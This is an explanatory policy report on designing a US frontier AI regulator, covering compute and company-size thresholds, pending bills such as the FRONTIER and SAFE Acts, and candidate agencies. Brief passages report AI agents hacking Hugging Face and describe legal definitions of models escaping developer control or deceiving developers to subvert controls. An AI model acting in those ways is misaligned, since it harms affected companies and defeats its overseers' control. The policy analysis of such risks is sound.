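# Designing a regulator for frontier AI: what it covers, who runs it and how it detects harm early

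## What a frontier AI regulator is and why one is proposed

A frontier AI regulator is a public body that oversees how companies build, use and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies or other bodies that train these models are called frontier developers. Hiring software, medical devices and driverless cars mostly fall to other authorities, and the regulator would not license AI research in general. Legislators need a threshold they can measure, so they usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

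The argument for a frontier AI regulator is that frontier models could do harm on a scale that fines and lawsuits cannot put right. The FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill of 2026, sets thresholds for such harm. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text describes a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes materially to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of the ways the bill lists, such as by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

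In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and the incident prompted several of that year's bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support federal legislation, according to the legal research institute LawAI. These events are good evidence that AI systems can carry out serious attacks on computers, but much weaker evidence that they could cause mass death, a risk for which the case still relies on forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

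President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and has encouraged the industry to police itself. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is co-writing a rival bill, replies that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her point applies even to developers with excellent safety staff, because those staff answer to managers who lose money when a release is delayed, and competitors don't have to follow their advice. A public body can bind all the developers at once, which is probably its main advantage. Many voters seem to want one. In an Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

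### Where in a model's life a regulator can step in

A developer builds a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, thousands of chips run for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting text. In post-training, the developer tunes the weights on worked examples, graded answers and practice tasks until the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and can carry out long jobs on its own. Staff test the model for ordinary quality and for dangerous abilities, and may invite independent outside evaluators to do the same. Employees often use the model inside the company well before its public release, for instance to write code for its successor. To release the model, the developer either offers it as a service, which the developer can monitor and switch off, or publishes the weights,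 which anyone can then copy.

A regulator can intervene earliest with the suppliers of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never passed, would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check who their foreign customers were. Before training starts, a regulator can ask developers to register or submit a risk assessment. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory assessments before both training and internal use, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Before release, officials can review a developer's test results or run their own tests. After release, they can collect incident reports and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, though such an order achieves little once copies of the weights are circulating.

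A regulator's reach depends heavily on definitions. The 2024 bill required review at deployment, which it defined as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could have used a powerful model internally for a year without triggering that review. The July text of the FRONTIER Act extends emergency orders to development and internal use as well as deployment. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs is co-writing, would have government evaluators test models before internal use too.

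### The five functions of a regulator

At whatever stage it acts, a regulator writes rules, gathers information, supervises companies, enforces the rules and advises the government. One office doesn't have to do all of this, and none would under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit severe risks. The Under Secretary would also keep a register of large developers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model. These tasks make the office the administering body. Licensed outside evaluators would do most of the supervision, which is the continuing check on whether a company's precautions are adequate. The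 largest developers would have to hire an evaluator and give it access to their unredacted records at any time.

Enforcement would fall to other officials. The Attorney General, along with state attorneys general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend a dangerous model. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would do some of the advisory work and report every year on whether the outside evaluators were still independent of the industry.

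A testing institute does much less than this. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, gathers information by testing models and gives advice, but a developer that refuses it access or ignores its findings breaks no federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a congressional discussion draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI a basis in statute. That would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would become a regulator only if Congress also gave it powers over developers. The SAFE draft would do so by letting CAISI require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

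Voluntary accords have a similar gap. AP reports that the one AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mainly on internal and external auditors. It therefore provides information and some supervision, but nobody can fine a company for withdrawing. Informal pressure may fill part of the gap. Under a proposed licensing system, developers would need approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the government has some practical control over releases today, but no statute sets a standard that a company could cite to contest a decision.

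A law can regulate AI developers without creating a regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down.

### The timing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty of controlling a new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

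The 2024 Senate bill has become dated in a similar way. It would have let the regulator require tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but expressly barred it from requiring tests for anything else. Nineteen months later, the FRONTIER Act listed escape from a developer's control as a catastrophic risk. It would also require developers to report cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. By November 2026, legislators were drafting rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The 2024 bill did order regular studies of unforeseen risks, but the first would not have been due until three years after the bill became law.

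Acting early also means relying on tools that are not ready. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks.

Waiting to regulate carries risks. Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published, and AP reports that the president sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, which is unlikely to make late intervention easier. Legislation is also slow, even when its sponsors want to move quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow" in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most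 of the SAFE draft would take effect only after a further 18 months.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, as he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For AI this suggests a statute that fixes the goal and leaves detailed methods to rules that officials can revise. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, similarly proposes one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, with licensed evaluators competing to find better ways of checking it. The weakness of both ideas is that the industry can lobby over whatever is left to discretion. Flexible methods are also of limited use if the government can act only at a late stage. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked its sponsors for tools that would let the government press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

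### Earlier proposals, 2016 to 2024

The idea of an AI agency is about ten years old. What follows is history, and none of it became law.

Matthew Scherer's 2016 law review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be optional, but it would limit a maker's liability. Makers of uncertified systems would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a stricter agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would sort algorithms by risk and could require its approval for the most dangerous ones before they reached the market.

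*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, turned the focus to frontier models, which neither earlier author was writing about. It argued that the most capable general-purpose models need their own rules for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what was being built, and a way to ensure compliance, possibly through licences.

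The 2024 Senate bill turned much of this into legislative text. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would have designed a standard evaluation for developers to run before deployment. It could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing a model, and prohibited its deployment if the risks were still not sufficiently mitigated. A developer whose model was prohibited could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill also covered data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real data centres run well below their theoretical maximum. The bill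 lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction.

### The proposals of 2026 and what is law

Four proposals recur in the current American debate.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, combines published safety frameworks, licensed outside evaluators and emergency orders. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revision under which stricter state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, and which would reportedly add audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
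- The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, who published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service records, a discussion draft on 2 December. It would set government safety standards, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release.
- OpenAI's federal blueprint dates from June 2026. It calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchasing to safety requirements.
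- Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is also from June 2026. According to the company, a draft bill that leaked in October contains the framework's proposals, among them outside evaluators who register with the Department of Commerce and a government power to block a model only when a large and specified harm is imminent, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relates.

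Safety advocates criticized the leaked bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent legally. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's outline of 30 November, which is more recent than both the framework and the leak, includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in the first week of December, is the licensing proposal that Hashim and colleagues compare with current practice.

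None of these proposals was federal law on 5 December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version of the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's revision did not yet have Obernolte's formal support. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. For now, the federal government has only voluntary measures. These are the September accord and the agency reviews of new frontier models that an executive order set up shortly before June's discussion draft appeared, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

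The binding American rules on frontier safety are state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations in the areas these laws cover. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive action since December 2025, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of its main attempts has been a statute. The European Union's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

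## Deciding which developers and activities to cover

Most of the American proposals of 2026 put duties on only a few practices of a few developers: large training runs, internal use of the finished model, release, and storage of model weights. All four appear in the July text of the FRONTIER Act published by Trahan's office. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers danger from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.

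### Regulating practices and leaving research free

Publishing a new training method harms nobody until someone uses a great deal of computation to train a model with it. The resulting model is something that thieves can steal, that employees can misuse and that may act in ways nobody intended. Officials can also find the places where training happens. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the largest runs need so many scarce chips and so much electricity that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, each making such a run once or twice a year. Compliance would cost those companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. A rule covering only runs above 10^26 FLOP would leave out most university labs without a specific exemption, because such a run cost more than $100 million in 2024, according to *Legal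 Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

Belfield sorts the duties into four groups. Developers tell the government about a planned training run, describe how they protect the training process and the weights, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

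Biologists drew a similar line in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA methods, which join genes from different organisms, had raised fears that a laboratory might create a new pathogen, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, called for weakened host bacteria in riskier work, and barred a short list of experiments, including growing more than about 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products. Other genetic research carried on, and from 1978 NIH relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the early fears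 had been exaggerated.

The NIH guidelines are good evidence that officials can regulate hazardous practices without licensing a whole science, but weaker evidence that the same approach would bind AI companies. The guidelines were binding only on laboratories that took NIH money, while private firms followed them voluntarily, and frontier developers don't depend on government grants. The significance of a limit of 10^26 operations also changes from year to year, while that of a 10-litre limit stays much the same.

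The main objection to leaving research free is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and each finding brings dangerous models closer to falling below the regulatory threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2×10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 1.25×10^25 after four years. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers only models that take more than 10^26 operations, so it would exclude the model after one year. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains, or better ways of spreading a training run over many sites, would make compute-based regulation much less worthwhile.

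Supporters reply that the biggest developers can use the same discoveries on far more chips, so they will usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives a regulator watching them some warning. How much warning depends on how fast the costs fall. Supporters also note that legislators can lower the line or add a test of what models can do. For models that still aren't covered, Anthropic (2026) proposes public spending on defences that make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whoever built the model.

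None of these replies fully answers the objection, but controlling research looks worse. Officials would have to judge ideas before anyone had tried them at scale, the rules would also restrict safety research, and laboratories in other countries could still publish. The objection seems to be a better reason to avoid a fixed threshold than to restrict research.

The proposals do cover research carried out by AI models. Anthropic lists automated research and development among the risks that developers should test for, because a model that speeds up research in certain fields could bring on the other dangers sooner. Under that approach, a developer's scientists can still study what they like, but the company has to assess the effects of its models doing research.

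### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what covered developers must guard against. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would qualify. It excludes the loss of value of equity from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price would not count toward the $1 billion.

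The harm must also happen in one of the ways the bill lists, such as through the model's help with a weapon or its escape from the developer's control. The bill excludes lawful federal government activity, information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Anthropic recommends the definition in California's SB 53, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

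The words "single incident" narrow the test. Twenty separate attacks costing $100 million each would do $2 billion of damage but would not meet the test unless a court treated them as one incident. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, used a wider definition that included serious erosion of civil liberties and of competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

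If the bill were widened to cover harms such as discrimination, its coverage threshold would no longer match its purpose. Small, cheap models can discriminate in hiring or lending, and a regulator that looks only at models above 10^26 operations would miss nearly all of them. CDT's point is a stronger reason to have other laws for those harms than to widen this one.

### Drawing the line by training computation

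Legislators like thresholds based on training computation because developers can measure it, and estimate it before a run begins, and outsiders can check it. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable. But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions based on such proxies easily drift from their purpose, especially once companies have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

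The simplest way for a developer to stay below a compute threshold is to split the training. It might train a model with 9×10^25 operations and then add 3×10^25 in later tuning. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification to that of the original run, which in this example gives a total of 1.2×10^26 operations.

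Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. The student picks up much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the computation. The FRONTIER Act's formula does not mention the teacher's training, so a student that took 2×10^25 operations would apparently fall outside the definition even if its teacher took 5×10^26. A rival can also distil somebody else's model without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic wants developers to watch for this and proposes channels for reporting it to the regulator and to one another. That would help officials find such models but would not bring them under the rules. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million.

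A regulator also has to decide how to treat outsiders who modify a developer's model. When a developer publishes its weights, thousands of people may fine-tune them. If the computation used in the original training run counts toward each person's total, a student with one graphics card would be regulated as a frontier developer. If it counts toward no one's, a company could remove a model's safeguards without having to report it. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a workable compromise. It treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

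A general threshold also misses specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The FRONTIER Act applies only to foundation models, which must have broad training data and a wide range of uses, so a narrow model for designing viruses would not be covered, whatever its size.

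### Drawing it by the size of the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate large AI companies as organisations, with coverage based on, for example, their yearly spending on AI research and development. A single model is awkward to regulate because developers constantly change their models and combine them with other software. Weak security and careless internal use are also faults of the organisation, and a company can have them whatever the size of its latest model.

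By contrast, LawAI argues in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the special difficulties of advanced models come from the models themselves, and that the companies behind them vary a great deal. Both sides have a point. Spending identifies the organisations that can afford supervision and probably need it, but a big budget does not prove that a model is dangerous, and a small company with a distilled model may need supervision too.

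The reach of a company test also depends on whether a developer must meet all of its conditions or only one. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, King supports the bill but objects that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never count as "very large". King would let either figure trigger the tier. This seems right, because revenue gives some indication of how many customers a company has, but a lab with no customers can still have its weights stolen or lose control of a model it uses in-house.

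The sponsors have already fixed part of this problem. Their June discussion draft set a revenue threshold even for the lowest category of frontier developer, so a rich lab with no sales would have had no obligations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the state laws differ on this point. The July bill has no revenue floor at the bottom tier, a change welcomed in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. The commentary goes too far when it adds that the new spending test will bring labs with modest revenue into the heavier tiers, because the test will do so only once a lab's revenue over three years passes $50 million.

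Other parts of the company test are hard to game. The bill counts spending over the previous 36 months, however the accountants record it, and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. It also includes affiliates' figures, so that a parent company can't hide its size by moving a lab into a subsidiary. But the definition of "affiliate" looks faulty. Every branch of it refers to control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading would leave out a subsidiary that the parent controls directly. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that, and a few words would fix it.

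### Drawing it by capability or by use

A capability test covers models based on what they can do, even if they were trained with little computation. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. King suggests that the Department of Commerce choose a set of demanding benchmarks, and that any model with a high enough score on at least one of them should count as a frontier model.

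As Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it, so a capability test cannot trigger duties that apply before training. It also gives companies that want to stay outside the rules a reason to test their models carelessly or tune them to do badly on the chosen benchmarks. Somebody also has to test the models of companies that are not yet required to test anything. A capability test therefore works better as a way to add models that the computation test missed than as the only test.

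Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI for a sensitive task, whatever the model's size. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, put duties on both the developers and the business users of systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices, which the privacy group EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Use-based rules suit harms that depend on context but are a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because criminals who want a weapon will not register as users and a general-purpose model has no fixed use to regulate.

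They can also miss what happens inside a developer. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill might well not have covered that breach, because it began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

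### The tests in current laws and proposals

Most legislators have combined these approaches. The table gives the main tests as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, bottom tier | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Same | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
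| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Same | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, per year |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | None |
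| California's SB 53, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

The European and Californian rules already apply, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. California's law, SB 53, puts lighter duties on developers that meet its computation threshold but have less revenue.

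The FRONTIER Act would add duties at each of three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. "Large" developers would also have to register, to publish and follow a safety framework, and to pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. "Very large" developers, roughly five companies according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, would also need a licensed outside evaluator.

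A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times higher than one of 10^25. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covers models that are now several generations old, and in Anthropic's test the money conditions mostly determine which developers are covered. The EU has no money condition, so its threshold applies to small companies too. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, after considering factors such as the size of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users.

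On a strict reading, the Kill Switch test leaves out the newest systems. A model released this month had no sales last year, so the bill would not cover it until it had a year of large sales.

### Five invented developers

To show the differences with numbers, this example assumes that these five developers all earn their revenue from AI and that all their AI spending counts as research and development.

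| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue over 36 months (latest year) | AI spending over 36 months (latest year) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an established company | 8×10^26 | $20 billion ($10 billion) | $30 billion ($14 billion) | Very large | Meets it |
| Birch, a research start-up | 2×10^26 | $10 million ($8 million) | $3 billion ($1.8 billion) | Bottom tier | Meets it on spending |
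| Cedar, a thrifty developer | 6×10^25 | $1.2 billion ($900 million) | $1.5 billion ($700 million) | Outside | Meets it on revenue |
| Dogwood, a university lab | 5×10^23 | None | $20 million ($8 million) | Outside | Outside |
| Elm, a fine-tuning firm | Adds 10^24 to a published model of 2×10^26 | $3 million ($2 million) | $5 million ($3 million) | Unclear, at most the bottom tier | Outside |

Alder is an easy case, and every test in the earlier table except perhaps the Kill Switch Act's would cover it.

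Birch has spent three times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a "large" developer but still misses that tier because its revenue is $40 million too low. It would have to report incidents and describe its models, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. California would treat it much the same. Birch does meet Anthropic's test because of its spending in the latest year. That test requires more than $1 billion in a year, so Birch would have missed it too if it had spent exactly $1 billion in each of the three years.

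Now suppose Cedar has used distillation and better training methods to match Birch's model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The FRONTIER Act would put no duties on Cedar. Anthropic's test would cover it, and so would the EU's if Cedar offered the model in Europe. Of the five, Cedar is the best argument for a lower threshold or a capability test, because it is a large commercial developer that could easily afford to comply.

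Dogwood falls outside everything, as the drafters intend. Its researchers could even publish the training method that Cedar used.

Elm is the hardest case. Suppose it has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and tuned the model for hacking. Its 10^24 operations are far below the thresholds in SB 1047 and the European guidelines, and no sensible spending test would cover a firm so small. Regulating Elm as a developer would mean regulating thousands of harmless hobbyists too. A regulator can do more when the original developer decides whether to publish the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act lists publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model.

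### Who may change the thresholds

Any numbers legislators choose will go out of date, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any computation threshold include a way to update it. The July bill gives this job to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusions. But the Under Secretary could only raise them, so Congress would have to pass another law to bring in a developer like Cedar.

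There is a case for letting the regulator narrow the law's coverage but not widen it. As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and the regulator should be able to exempt the harmless ones. Belfield wrote in 2024 that governments intended to raise the 10^26 threshold so that it would affect only a small number of frontier systems. The restriction on widening coverage would also prevent officials from extending the agency's reach to small firms without a vote in Congress.

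The critics reply that costs are falling in two ways. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the computation threshold, while more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, and nobody knows which will matter more in five years. King asks that the Under Secretary be able to move the threshold in either direction, and the Canary Institute commentary also calls for a power to lower it. The bill supports their position by instructing the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when doing so. Yet if the Under Secretary followed those instructions and concluded that the computation threshold was too high, the bill would give them no power to lower it.

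Other laws and proposals divide the power to update the criteria differently. The European Commission can amend the EU's computation threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year. Under the Senate's 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend changes each year and leaves the decision to the legislature. Requiring a vote gives a new threshold more legitimacy and makes it harder to challenge in court, but it brings back the delay that an updating power is meant to avoid.

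Letting the Under Secretary either raise or lower the computation threshold looks like the better choice, and the July bill already contains most of the protection that developers would need. Any change must go through public notice and comment, cannot take effect until 180 days after final publication, and applies only to obligations that arise afterwards. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill, so the July text remains the latest available.

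## Choosing the body that administers the rules

Congress can let officials update thresholds and technical standards, but it then has to decide which officials. The table compares six bodies that could administer the rules.

| Candidate | Legal powers | Time to create | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New independent commission | Whatever Congress grants | Longest, unless it takes over existing staff | Must recruit nearly everyone | Members from both parties, recorded votes |
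| Office in an existing department | Whatever Congress grants | Months | Lawyers and rule-writers at once, AI specialists later | One cabinet secretary |
| Testing centre with added powers | None over developers today | Short, since testers are already at work | Strong on testing, weak on enforcement | One cabinet secretary |
| Security agencies | Mostly over government systems | None | Strong on hacking and weapons | Mainly closed congressional oversight |
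| Sector regulators | Strong within one industry | None | Know how their industry uses AI | Established procedures and courts |
| State offices | State law, unless Congress displaces it | Short or none | Small teams | Governor and state legislature |

Legal powers should probably count least in choosing the regulator, because Congress can grant much the same powers to any federal body. Experienced staff and readiness should count more, because Congress cannot create experienced staff by passing a law, and there will be no working rules until the body is ready.

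### A new commission or an office in a department

In June 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested a new commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants. Five commissioners head the NRC, and no more than three may come from one party. Congress created it in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Most of the current bills would put the Department of Commerce in charge of frontier AI, where a similar conflict could arise because the department also helps American companies sell abroad. A commission would also be more independent of the White House, though since 2025 the Supreme Court has let President Trump remove members of several similar bodies.

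The drawback of a new commission is the time it takes to set up. The NRC opened in January 1975, about three months after Ford signed the law, but it took over the old commission's regulatory staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed a year, from July 2010 to July 2011, even though it also inherited staff and powers from other agencies. It could not supervise many non-bank lenders until it got a director in January 2012. An AI commission would have little to inherit besides CAISI's testers, so it seems reasonable to guess that its first binding rules would take two years.

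Commissions also decide by vote, which is awkward if officials have to stop a model within hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission struggled with this during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a reorganisation the next year put its chair in sole charge of emergencies at particular plants. An AI commission could give its chair similar emergency powers from the start.

An office in an existing department can use the department's lawyers and rule-writing procedures from its first day. It answers to one cabinet secretary, so Congress knows whom to question when something goes wrong. The same chain of command lets the secretary or the president overrule the office's experts.

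The regulator could sit in a department other than Commerce. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would assign the work to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have experience with classified work and very large computers. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), and Biometric Update reports that developers above a computation threshold would have to take part before they could market their models. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation.

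Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The options include technical standards, licensing, a new agency and, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes, even nationalisation. Testing first and choosing a regulator afterwards fits Collingridge's advice to keep early decisions easy to correct. But Congress has not yet passed the act, and it would have to pass another law to set up the permanent system.

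### Testers, security agencies and sector regulators

CAISI already tests frontier models, so it could start sooner than a new office. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, so a later secretary could presumably close it about as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

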